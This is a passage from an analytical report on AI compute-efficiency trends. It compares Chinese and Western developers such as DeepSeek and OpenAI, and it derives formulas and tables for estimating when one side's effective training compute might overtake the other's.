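| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 2012–2023 | Effective compute, language models | 8.4 months | 2.7x |
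| Patel and Han | 2019–2025 | FLOP for small models to match benchmark scores | 13 months | 1.9x |
| NanoGPT speedrun | 2024–2026 | Training time to a fixed target | about 5 months | about 5.5x |

### The Densing law

Discussions of Chinese AI often cite a much faster rate from *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024), a paper by researchers mainly at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The paper measures capability density, or how much a model can do for each parameter it has. This is the estimated number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same benchmark results, divided by the number the model actually has. A model with 3 billion parameters that performs like a 6-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 2.

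*Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026) summarises work in which a trend fitted to 29 widely used open models showed density doubling about every 3.3 months, or growing more than 12x per year. Adding this figure to the table above would suggest that efficiency doubles about 2.5 times as fast as Ho and colleagues estimated.

The two rates are not comparable, because the Densing law is based on parameter count and doesn't account for training data. For example, training a model with 8 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens takes 4.8×10²² FLOP by the 6 × N × D rule. A later model with 2 billion parameters might match it after training on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 1.8×10²³ FLOP. Density would have quadrupled, but compute efficiency would have fallen, because the later model used nearly four times as much training compute. Developers make this trade because a smaller model takes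 less compute to run. Small models are also often trained on the outputs of larger ones, and the density figure leaves out the compute used to train those larger models.

The trend also doesn't hold for factual knowledge. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026. Density on reasoning benchmarks doubles roughly every 3.5 months. At that rate, factual accuracy at a given model size should have risen by about 15 percentage points a year, but it rose by about 1.6 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

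The Densing law is useful for estimating how much memory a model of a given quality will need, or how cheaply a company can serve it, but it should not go into a calculation of effective compute.

### OpenAI's pretraining losses

Until recently, outsiders had to study efficiency with public models that were often well behind the frontier. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's own data in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The paper covers pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text, before further training teaches it to follow instructions and solve problems. It gives the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on a sample of the company's code that was kept out of training. The loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for the model that began solving open mathematical problems in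 2026.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. They fitted a line with one bend to the losses, leaving out an internal OpenAI model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

Loss falls both when a developer uses more compute and when its methods improve, and OpenAI did not publish how much compute each model used, so we can't conclude that compute efficiency is growing seven times as fast as before. Efficiency can also improve while loss stays flat. If a later model reached GPT-4's loss with half the compute, efficiency doubled.

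The size of the acceleration also depends on an unusually slow earlier period. Suppose effective compute had been growing at the historical rate of 13.5x per year (5x from compute and 2.7x from efficiency), and that each tenfold increase lowers the loss by the same amount. For the loss to fall 7.1 times as fast, effective compute would then have to grow by a factor of 13.5^7.1, or about 100 million, each year. That is impossible, so the effective compute used in OpenAI's pretraining must have been growing far more slowly than the general trend before 2026.

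The individual losses support the same conclusion. Loss fell by about 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in at most a year. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came nearly three years later. A single trend line from 2022 to early 2026 combines a steep drop with a long plateau, so its slope does not match the rate of change in either period.

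In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) offers a mundane explanation for the acceleration. OpenAI, gw suggests, had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and unused computing capacity within a few months. In OpenAI's similar account, Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and only in smaller part to AI automating the work, although AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the latest models.

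Part of the plateau may come from the measurement. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI did not correct for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. A tokenizer that cuts the same text into fewer, longer tokens makes each token harder to predict, which raises the loss per token even if the model is equally good. Comparisons between companies have the same problem. Microsoft's MAI-2 Base, at 0.819, is a rare exception because Microsoft uses OpenAI's tokenizer and OpenAI gave it access to the test data.

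Older efficiency rates are a bad guide to any one developer's progress over a few years, because its rate may not be constant. Ho and colleagues' figure of 8.4 months is an average over a decade and many laboratories. An analyst who used it to predict OpenAI's losses would have expected steady falls from 2023 to 2025 and missed the steep fall in 2026.

### Two rates for the same pair of models

Pretraining loss also misses much of the improvement in models since 2024. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and developers reward it for good results. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on this later stage. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) points to two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that have almost the same loss but very different capability scores, and credits much of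 the gap in scores to reinforcement learning.

GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and o3, released eleven months later, make a good test of the methods. IT之家 gives their losses and their scores on Anthropic's in-house version of the ECI, along with those of GPT-4.5, a larger model. Converting a better score into an efficiency gain requires knowing how much compute would have produced the same improvement. OpenAI has not published the compute figures, so this example assumes that GPT-4.5 used ten times as much compute as GPT-4o and that this alone explains the difference between them.

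| Measure | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3 | Gain from GPT-4o to o3, in tenfold steps of compute | Efficiency gain | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | 0.904 | 0.876 | 0.902 | 0.002 / 0.028 = 0.07 | 1.2x | 46 months |
| Capability index | 127 | 137 | 149 | 22 / 10 = 2.2 | 158x | 1.5 months |

Efficiency barely improved in those eleven months when measured by loss, but it grew by a factor of more than 100 when measured by the index. Different assumptions change these numbers, but the gap between them remains large. If GPT-4.5 used only five times as much compute as GPT-4o, the gains are 1.1x by loss and 35x by the index. The table also assumes that o3 used no more training compute than GPT-4o. If reinforcement learning doubled o3's total, the 158x gain falls to 79x.

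Both calculations are valid, but they measure different things. Loss measures how efficiently OpenAI pretrained the two models, while the index reflects everything that made o3 better, including the long chains of reasoning it writes before answering. That reasoning uses extra compute for every question, which training compute doesn't include. Part of the 158x therefore comes from moving compute from training to inference rather than using less of it.

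The difference has become more important as AI capabilities have improved faster. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best ECI score began rising 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. However, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found no change of pace on a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, possibly because developers had not trained for those conditions. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR has since estimated that Anthropic's capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (interval roughly 1.3x to 3x). METR also estimated that AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the change.

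By a rough calculation, the 2024 acceleration alone would raise the estimate of efficiency growth from 2.7x to about 28x per year. This again assumes that effective compute grew 13.5x per year before the acceleration, that index points rise with the logarithm of effective compute, and that physical training compute kept growing 5x per year. An index rising 90% faster then implies that effective compute grew about 140x per year, so efficiency would have to grow about 28x per year. Much of that 28x is inference compute and training aimed at tasks like those in the benchmarks, so projecting it forward would be reckless. But the 2.7x rate describes only pretraining up to 2023. Over three years, efficiency growth would multiply effective compute by about 20 at the lower rate and about 22,000 at the higher one.

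## Comparing the efficiency of Chinese and Western developers

Published rates of efficiency growth mix developers from many countries. A comparison of China and the West would ideally use one doubling time for each. The procedure for estimating them would be:

1. Choose a Chinese and a Western model that are about equally capable and came out at about the same time.
2. Find the training compute of each.
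3. Divide the Western figure by the Chinese one. A ratio of 3 means that the Chinese developer needed a third of the compute.
4. Repeat this with later pairs to see how the ratio changes.

If the ratio goes from R₁ to R₂ in t years, then

Chinese efficiency growth = Western efficiency growth × (R₂ / R₁)^(1/t)

Suppose the ratio of Chinese to Western efficiency was 2 in 2024 and 4 in 2026, and that Western efficiency grew 2.7x per year, doubling every 8.4 months. The ratio would have grown 1.41x per year, so Chinese efficiency would have grown 3.8x per year, doubling about every 6 months. But if each ratio could be too high or too low by a factor of two, Chinese growth could be anywhere from 1.9x to 7.6x per year, with doubling times from 13 months down to 4. That range is too wide to tell whether Chinese efficiency was growing faster or slower than Western efficiency.

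Real ratios are often less certain than that. For the training compute of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) uses 3.8×10²⁶ FLOP, while Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, use about 4×10²⁷ FLOP, about ten times as much. OpenAI has published neither figure.

Developers who release their models' weights don't reliably publish compute either. *What Carries Forward?* (Ul Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the documentation of 41 open models or groups of models against 24 disclosure criteria. Only two met the criterion for the compute of the final training run, although some others gave GPU-hours or a compute budget without enough detail to meet it. DeepSeek's first three entries each scored 6 out of 24, and its later ones scored 5, 4 and 3.

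Matching models by capability is also difficult. *How far behind are open models* compares open and closed models on 17 benchmarks. The open models trailed by four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on those with private questions, and results were similar for Chinese models alone. A Chinese model that matches a Western one on public tests may therefore be level with a Western model about four months older. Effective compute has historically grown 13.5x per year, or 2.4x in four months, so an apparent fivefold efficiency advantage would shrink to about twofold. Some of the difference between public and private results may come from outside companies running the open models badly during private tests. But Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, also finds closed models more robust than open ones with similar scores.

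### DeepSeek-V3

The best-documented case is DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that only some of its parameters work on each token. According to DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active at a time, and it learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual rule uses the active parameters:

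6 × 37×10⁹ × 14.8×10¹² = 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP

The reported GPU-hours are consistent with the compute figure of 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP. Pretraining took 2.664 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800s, or about 54 days on DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips. Dividing the compute by the GPU-hours gives 3.4×10¹⁴ FLOP/s per chip, which is about 35% of the H800's peak speed with 16-bit numbers and 17% of its peak with 8-bit numbers. This speed is believable because DeepSeek used a mixture of number formats.

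The table compares V3 with three American models that DeepSeek tested alongside it. Arena-Hard is a test of open-ended conversation, AIME is a mathematics competition, and Chinese SimpleQA is a set of factual questions in Chinese.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Arena-Hard | AIME 2024 | Chinese SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3×10²⁴ | 85.5 | 39.2 | 64.8 |
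| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | not published | 85.2 | 16.0 | 51.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8×10²⁵ | 69.3 | 23.3 | 50.4 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | about 4×10²⁵, speculative | 80.4 | 9.3 | 59.3 |

Of the American models, only Meta's Llama 3.1 has a firm compute figure. It uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. The GPT-4o figure comes from Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), which gives a guess of 4×10²⁵ FLOP for OpenAI's o1, assuming that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o with little extra training.

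V3 used about a twelfth as much compute as either model, but it came out five to seven months later, when everyone's methods had improved. Correcting for that improvement at 2.7x per year leaves V3 about seven or eight times as efficient. This estimate may be too low for the comparison with Llama, since V3 scored higher on all three tests. But Meta had chosen a design that needed a lot of compute, so V3's lead over Llama doesn't show that DeepSeek was more efficient than the most efficient American developer.

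GPT-4o is a closer match in capability. On a composite of four benchmarks in SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up*, it scores 95.5 and V3 scores 94.1. Despite the similar averages, V3 is far ahead in competition mathematics but behind both GPT-4o and Claude on factual questions in English. DeepSeek says it devoted more of the training data to Chinese knowledge.

DeepSeek also trained V3 partly on the outputs of a reasoning model from its R1 series. In a test on V3's predecessor, this technique raised the score on a set of mathematics problems from 74.6 to 83.2. The 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP doesn't include the compute used for the R1 model. Ho and colleagues excluded models trained this way from their *Rosetta Stone* efficiency estimates, because the other model's compute can distort the relationship between training compute and capability. That rule would exclude V3, and therefore both of these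 pairs.

The famous $5.6 million cost comes from the same technical report. DeepSeek counted 2.788 million GPU-hours (2.664 million for pretraining, 119,000 to let the model handle longer text and 5,000 for later training) and multiplied them by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The result is a reasonable estimate of the cost of repeating the final run for someone who already knows exactly what to do. It leaves out earlier research and experiments, as DeepSeek states, and it isn't what the company paid for its chips.

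### A 2026 model without a good match

DeepSeek released preview versions of its V4 models in April 2026. The figures in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) imply that pretraining took 9.7×10²⁴ FLOP (6 × 49×10⁹ × 33×10¹²) for the larger model, V4-Pro, and 2.5×10²⁴ FLOP for the smaller V4-Flash. These totals exclude the reinforcement learning that followed.

DeepSeek's estimated efficiency advantage depends mostly on which American developer it is compared with. DeepSeek reports that V4-Pro, at its highest reasoning effort, beats GPT-5.2 on standard reasoning benchmarks, but OpenAI hasn't published GPT-5.2's compute, so we can't compare their efficiency. Grok 4 used an estimated 5×10²⁶ FLOP, and V4-Pro is almost certainly at least as capable, which would make DeepSeek more than 50 times as efficient as xAI was nine months earlier. However, Epoch AI thinks Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size. Compared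 with an equally capable Claude model from 2026, which probably used less than 1×10²⁶ FLOP, V4-Pro's advantage would be about tenfold at most, and there might be none.

Comparing DeepSeek's own models with each other avoids this problem but gives only a loose bound. The base version of V4-Flash beats that of V3.2, a descendant of V3, on most of DeepSeek's internal benchmarks. V3 alone took 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP, so Flash needed at most three-quarters as much compute as V3.2. DeepSeek's efficiency therefore grew by at least 1.3x in 16 months, a doubling time of 40 months or less. The real doubling time is probably much shorter, but these figures aren't enough to estimate it.

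### Differences between developers

A regression can use hundreds of models that have no close match. Mertens and colleagues took 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, leaving out reasoning models, and tried to explain their scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. Their equation is

ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.789 × log₁₀ C + period + developer + remainder

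where y is the score as a fraction, corrected for guessing, and C is training compute. The period term captures progress that all developers shared, the developer term captures a company's own methods, and the remainder belongs to the individual model. Dividing a term by 0.789 and raising 10 to that power converts it into a compute factor. OpenAI's developer term is 0.805, for example, so OpenAI got as much from its compute as a typical small developer would have got from 10 times as much.

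Shared progress multiplied compute efficiency by 7.5 between the first and last of the study's three periods, or very roughly 3.5x per year. Efficiency differed by up to 61x between developers, and even among models from the same developer, those at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. The table converts the developer terms into compute factors.

| Developer | Country | Efficiency relative to small developers |
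|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | China | 2.3x |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | China | 7x |
| 01.AI | China | 23x |
| Meta | United States | 5x |
| Google | United States | 6x |
| Anthropic | United States | 9x |
| OpenAI | United States | 10x |
| xAI | United States | 13x |
| Microsoft | United States | about 60x |
| Nvidia | United States | about 60x |

There is no clear national pattern. The geometric average is 7x for the three Chinese developers and 15x for the seven American ones, but the American average falls to 8x without Microsoft and Nvidia. Those two have high factors partly because some of their small models learned from larger ones, whose compute the study doesn't count. The estimates for the closed developers are also extremely uncertain. With the effect of compute held fixed, OpenAI's 95% interval runs from about 0.2x to 550x.

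DeepSeek's low position looks like a mistake. Mertens and colleagues give V3 a training compute of 10²⁵·⁸ FLOP, which is what the 6 × N × D rule yields with all 671 billion parameters instead of the 37 billion active ones. This estimate is 18 times too high and makes DeepSeek look much less efficient than it was. Its true factor must be above 2.3x, but how far above depends on its other models.

The same error affects one of the study's checks on its main conclusion, that compute explains 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier. In the main analysis, the best model changes from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, and extra compute accounts for more than the whole improvement, or over four-fifths with the lower estimate of GPT-4.5's compute. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the most speculative compute figures, which made DeepSeek-V3 the best model. With their figure for V3, compute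 explains about 80% of the improvement over Llama 2. With 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP for V3 instead and everything else unchanged, it explains about a quarter. Scale may still dominate at the frontier, but V3 is evidence against that view.

### How methods cross borders

National efficiency rates can't differ much for long if developers keep learning from each other, and much of what they learn is in published papers. DeepSeek trained V4 with Muon, an algorithm for adjusting a model's parameters that came out of the American NanoGPT speedrun. Moonshot, a Beijing developer, had adapted it for large models before DeepSeek used it. DeepSeek in turn published multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs to process long texts. The method spread through the Chinese industry within a year, according to Huxiu's *美国AI专家实地考察中国实验室* (2026).

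Open weights let others examine and adapt a finished model. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) found that Chinese and American researchers work with Chinese open models at broadly similar rates. American developers can therefore use much of what DeepSeek and Alibaba learn, while Chinese developers learn less from American companies that keep their best models closed.

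Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Yao Shunyu worked at OpenAI before becoming Tencent's chief AI scientist, according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026). But pay gives researchers a reason to move in the other direction. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for living costs.

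The most disputed channel is distillation, or training on another model's outputs. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and the Shanghai developer MiniMax of doing this with Claude on a large scale. US federal agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models. *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that, according to analysts, this wasn't the only explanation for China's progress.

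Distillation can save a lot of compute. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens were enough to transfer much of R1's reasoning ability to smaller models, while MiniMax may have collected some 100 billion tokens from Claude. Distillation works less well with smaller student models. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, while a 32-billion-parameter student scored 72.6% and a 1.5-billion-parameter student only 28.9%.

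### Catching up costs less than leading

A frontier developer has to test many ideas that don't work to find the ones that do. A follower already knows that a result is possible, and often roughly how the leader achieved it. Improving efficiency therefore takes fewer resources for a follower than for a leader, but growth from catching up can stay fast only while the follower is behind.

Suppose a leader's efficiency doubles every year. A follower starts at a quarter of the leader's level and catches up in two years by copying the leader's methods, so its efficiency has grown 16-fold, or 4x per year. Copying can't take it past the leader, so its growth will then fall to 2x per year unless it finds better methods of its own. An analyst who extends both trend lines will instead predict that the follower is twice as efficient as the leader a year after catching up.

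Epoch AI asks whether followers can offset a tenfold disadvantage in compute. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen team, put the American advantage at 10 to 100 times, eWeek reports. A follower gains on the leader only from methods that help it more than they help the leader. Epoch AI considers these possibilities:

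- **Better inventions.** Scarcity may push followers to take risks on unusual ideas. But testing ideas takes compute, and some inventions, such as the transformer, save more at larger scale. Epoch AI expects the leaders to innovate faster.
- **Copying.** An academic team came close to reproducing Google DeepMind's protein-folding system AlphaFold 2 within seven months, and several laboratories built reasoning models within months of o1. Leaders copy too, however, and a new training run may take three months, during which they move on.
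- **Training on leaders' outputs.** This favours followers most, and Epoch AI guesses that it can cut the compute they need several-fold.

If "several-fold" means three to five times, a tenfold gap shrinks to twofold or threefold. Epoch AI concludes that followers probably can't close the gap completely. It has little evidence for the size of the distillation effect, but the argument that copying alone can't put a follower ahead doesn't depend on that number.

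Research spending offers a way to test the catch-up idea, because a follower that can skip failed experiments should spend a larger share of its research compute on final training runs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates this share for OpenAI and for two Chinese companies that had published accounts before going public. It converts the FLOP used to train each company's released models into dollars, using ranges for chip prices and utilization, and compares the result with reported spending on research compute.

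| Company and period | Research compute spending | Share for final runs | Implied spending on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

MiniMax fits the prediction, but Z.ai is close to OpenAI. MiniMax's higher share depends on one video model, Hailuo 02, which accounts for about 40% of its estimated training spending. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%, although that is too low because the research spending still includes work on them. Estimates for three companies, with wide error ranges, are not enough to confirm or refute the prediction.

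Comparing only final runs leaves out most spending on research compute. OpenAI spent 15 times as much as MiniMax on final runs but 35 times as much on research compute as a whole. If DeepSeek's final runs also took 9.6% to 22.6% of its research spending, the $5.6 million for V3 would imply a total of $25 million to $58 million.

### Scarcity or imitation?

Many observers think that the chip shortage has made Chinese developers more efficient. The policy analyst Kyle Chan told Congress in April 2026 that they were trying to get more out of limited compute. Jin and colleagues found that after the 2022 export controls, Chinese research shifted towards compute-saving topics such as compressing models and running them more efficiently. The timing is consistent with the controls having caused the shift, but doesn't prove that they did.

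Most of these topics concern adapting or running a finished model rather than training it. The same is true of some of the best-known Chinese advances. V4-Pro needs only 27% as much computation per token as V3.2 when it has a million tokens of text to read, and Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Alibaba techniques that can halve the memory a model takes up. These savings would not appear in a doubling time for training efficiency.

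The highest estimate of a Chinese advantage comes from Azhar and Petrovic, who visited 14 Chinese AI and robotics organisations. According to Huxiu, they estimated that China has an eighth of America's usable compute but that its models are six to eight months behind, and concluded that Chinese developers get four to seven times as much capability from their compute as scaling laws predict. This factor covers everything that the compute estimate doesn't explain, so it also includes the effects of distillation, uncounted chips and benchmark scores that overstate capability. Allowing for the difference between public and private benchmarks alone could reduce it to about 1.7 to 2.9 times.

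Spending is an even less reliable measure of efficiency. Hindustan Times' *How China gets better bang for its buck than America in AI* reports that Chinese technology companies will invest less than a tenth as much as American ones in data centres in 2026, though their models score nearly as well. But they spend less partly because they can't buy the most expensive chips, and data-centre spending also pays for running models for users.

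The other reading is that Chinese efficiency comes mostly from following the frontier. Yao Shunyu, who is more optimistic than most about China's chances, describes Chinese developers as "experts at optimising within existing frameworks" who have yet to define the next one. OpenAI introduced reasoning models and DeepSeek then built one with perhaps a tenth of the compute, which supports this view. DeepSeek's own inventions are evidence against it. On balance, the evidence suggests that the best Chinese developers train efficiently and have added useful methods of their own, but also save a good deal of compute by following the frontier.

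Relative efficiency growth can be estimated roughly without matched pairs. Before 2025, training compute grew about 3x to 3.5x per year in China and 4.2x to 4.4x elsewhere, and Epoch AI thinks the capability gap changed little. If Chinese models stayed the same number of months behind, their effective compute must have grown as fast as everyone else's, so their annual efficiency growth factor must have been 1.2 to 1.5 times as large. With efficiency growing 2.7x per year elsewhere, that means 3.2x to 4.0x in China, or a doubling time of six to seven months instead of 8.4. But this estimate includes everything Chinese developers gained from American models' outputs. China's faster efficiency growth would also disappear if the lag had grown by a month or two each year, and *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap has been widening since January 2025.

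A crossover calculation should therefore start with the same efficiency growth rate for both sides, then test a Chinese rate up to 1.5 times as high. If Chinese developers are already more efficient, the calculation should reduce the starting gap to reflect that. A threefold advantage today would divide the gap in effective compute by three, but it wouldn't change China's growth rate.

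## Calculating a crossover date and its uncertainty

A crossover date follows from three numbers: today's gap and the two sides' growth factors. If the leader has G times as much compute as the follower, then after t years

gap(t) = G × (g_leader / g_follower)^t

The lines meet when the gap equals 1. Taking logarithms and solving for t gives

years to crossover = ln G / (ln g_follower − ln g_leader)

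Suppose the leader has 8 times the follower's compute, and each year the leader's compute doubles while the follower's triples. The follower catches up in ln 8 / (ln 3 − ln 2) = 2.079 / 0.405 ≈ 5.1 years. At that point each side has about 280 times the follower's present compute.

The two growth factors enter the formula only through their ratio, so a small table covers most cases. The 7x column corresponds to the American lead over China when chips are counted by destination, and the 14x column to the lead when they are counted by owner.

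| Follower's growth factor / leader's | Gap of 3x | Gap of 7x | Gap of 14x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 11.5 years | 20.4 years | 27.7 years |
| 1.25 | 4.9 years | 8.7 years | 11.8 years |
| 1.5 | 2.7 years | 4.8 years | 6.5 years |
| 2 | 1.6 years | 2.8 years | 3.8 years |

An error in the growth rates usually shifts the crossover date more than an error in the gap. When the ratio of growth rates is 1.25, doubling the gap from 7x to 14x delays the crossover by about three years. Keeping the gap at 7x but lowering the ratio to 1.1 delays it by almost twelve. At a ratio of 1 the lines are parallel and never meet. Below 1 the formula gives a negative number, which means the lines crossed in the past, if they crossed at all.

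### Catching up with where the leader is now

A similar formula gives the time the follower needs to reach the leader's *present* level:

years to reach the leader's present level = ln G / ln g_follower

In the example, the follower reaches the leader's present level in ln 8 / ln 3, or 1.9 years. The leader keeps growing, so the follower will still be 3.7 times behind at that point. The lag is the time since the leader was at the follower's present level, which is ln G / ln g_leader = 3 years.

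People often mistake the catch-up time for the time to crossover because both seem to answer the question "when will China catch up?" The catch-up time is finite whenever the follower is growing, so readers may think the gap is closing even when the follower is falling further behind.

In January 2025, Epoch AI calculated that Chinese models would take about two years, or about 1.5 years on an alternative fit, to reach the level of training compute that the trend for all other models had reached by that month. This is easy to misread as a forecast of parity in January 2027, but the trend for other models would be higher by then.

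The catch-up times also reveal the gap between the fitted lines. Two years of growth at 2.9x is 2.9², or 8.4x, and a year and a half at 3.5x is 3.5^1.5, or 6.5x. (These gaps are approximate because Epoch AI rounded the times. If "two years" meant anything from 1.75 to 2.25, the gap was between 6.4x and 11x.)

| | Epoch AI's chosen lines | Lines with the lowest BIC |
|---|---|---|
| Growth per year, China and elsewhere | 2.9x and 4.8x | 3.5x and 4.3x |
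| Time for China to reach the others' January 2025 level | 2 years | 1.5 years |
| Gap in January 2025 | 8.4x | 6.5x |
| Lag in January 2025 | 16 months | 15 months |
| Change in the gap | widens 1.66x per year | widens 1.23x per year |
| Result of the crossover formula | −4.2 years | −9.1 years |
| Predicted gap in January 2027 | 23x | 10x |

Neither pair of lines crosses after January 2025, and the negative results do not represent real crossovers before then. The chosen lines would meet in late 2020 if extended backwards, but the Chinese line has a different slope before its 2021 breakpoint.

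In a more recent forecast, the July 2026 blog post *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) gives both a catch-up date and a crossover date. The post fits trend lines to the ECI scores of American and Chinese models. The catch-up date is 7 March 2027, eleven months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, when the Chinese line reaches that model's estimated score of 161. The two ECI lines never cross, but scaling01 found a crossover in late 2027 using a different index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Anyone quoting the post therefore has to say which result they mean.

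### Testing the predictions for January 2027

The two fits now predict quite different gaps, 23x and 10x, so comparing them with recent models should show which fit was better. The earliest data for this comparison is Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. For mid-2025, the chosen lines predicted a gap of about 11x and the lowest-BIC lines about 7x.

The list includes only four Chinese models: Z.ai's GLM-4-Plus (3.6×10²⁵ FLOP) and GLM-4 (1.2×10²⁵), ByteDance's Doubao-pro (2.5×10²⁵) and Huawei's Pangu Ultra (1.1×10²⁵). The four largest non-Chinese models with a compute estimate are xAI's Grok 3 (4.6×10²⁶), Claude Opus 4 (1.5×10²⁶), GPT-4.5 (6.4×10²⁵) and Llama 4 Behemoth (5.2×10²⁵), which Meta was still training. The geometric mean of the non-Chinese group is 6.6 times that of the Chinese group, close to the lowest-BIC prediction.

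That result depends heavily on GPT-4.5, whose training compute is unpublished. Epoch AI inferred 6.4×10²⁵ FLOP from benchmark scores, while another published estimate is 3.8×10²⁶. With the higher figure, the ratio becomes 10x and the chosen lines become the better fit.

Comparing only the largest models is even less stable. Before xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, the largest estimate on the list for a model from outside China was Gemini Ultra's 5×10²⁵ FLOP, just 1.4 times that of GLM-4-Plus. Grok 3 raised the ratio to 13. The estimate for GLM-4-Plus may also be too high, because Epoch AI inferred it from benchmarks. In a test on models with known compute, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and it overestimated all three Chinese models named in the test, DeepSeek-V2 by a factor of 4.6. An overestimate for GLM-4-Plus would make the gap look smaller than it is.

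The largest Chinese model with useful details for late 2026 is Moonshot's K3. *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that 104 billion of the model's 2.8 trillion parameters are active for each token, but the paper's abstract gives no token count. K3's predecessor was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens (*Kimi K2*, 2025), and DeepSeek's V4-Pro was trained on 33 trillion. These two counts give a plausible range for K3, so the 6 × N × D rule puts its training compute between 9.7×10²⁴ and 2.1×10²⁵ FLOP.

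The figures for American models are no more certain. Apart from the estimate for Grok 4 and Anthropic's upper limit for most of its 2026 models, they are all informal guesses. The forum post *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* suggests that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 were probably sized for 10 to 25 times the compute of the original GPT-4.

| American model | Training compute (FLOP) | Gap if K3 used 33 trillion tokens | Gap if K3 used 15.5 trillion tokens |
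|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 5×10²⁶ | 24x | 52x |
| Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5 | 2.1 to 5.3×10²⁶, speculative | 10x to 25x | 22x to 54x |
| Most Claude models from 2026 | under 1×10²⁶ | under 5x | under 10x |

Both predictions fall inside this range, so we can't choose between them from the data. The Grok 4 row is closest to a comparison of the largest models. It supports the wider prediction, or an even wider gap, but Grok 4 is one unusually large run, while Epoch AI's lines describe the ten largest models on each side. K3's figures also leave out reinforcement learning, and including it would narrow the gap somewhat.

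Estimates based on guesses about model size are weaker still. Before the details of K3 came out, a commenter on the LessWrong post *On Kimi K3, its capabilities and related discontents* guessed that it had 65 billion active parameters. The real number was 60% higher. The same commenter guesses 650 billion for Claude Opus 4.8 and 1.3 trillion for Mythos 5. If all three models trained on the same number of tokens, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 would have used about 6 and 12.5 times as much compute as K3. But developers who want the best result from a given compute budget increase training data in proportion to model size. Compute then grows with the square of model size, which would make the ratios 39 and 156.

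The growth rate outside China may have changed too. At 4.8x per year, frontier training compute would have grown 23-fold between January 2025 and January 2027, from Gemini Ultra's level to about 1.2×10²⁷ FLOP, more than twice the largest documented run. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 as smaller than Grok 4 and reports that the big companies were spending a lot of compute on experiments instead. If final runs outside China have grown more slowly than Chinese ones since 2025, the crossover formula changes sign. With a gap of 8.4x and Chinese growth of 2.9x per year, a crossover would be 14 years away if growth elsewhere were 2.5x, and under six years away if it were 2x. A crossover could happen even if American developers had more compute, because they would be using a smaller share of it on any one model.

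### Adding efficiency

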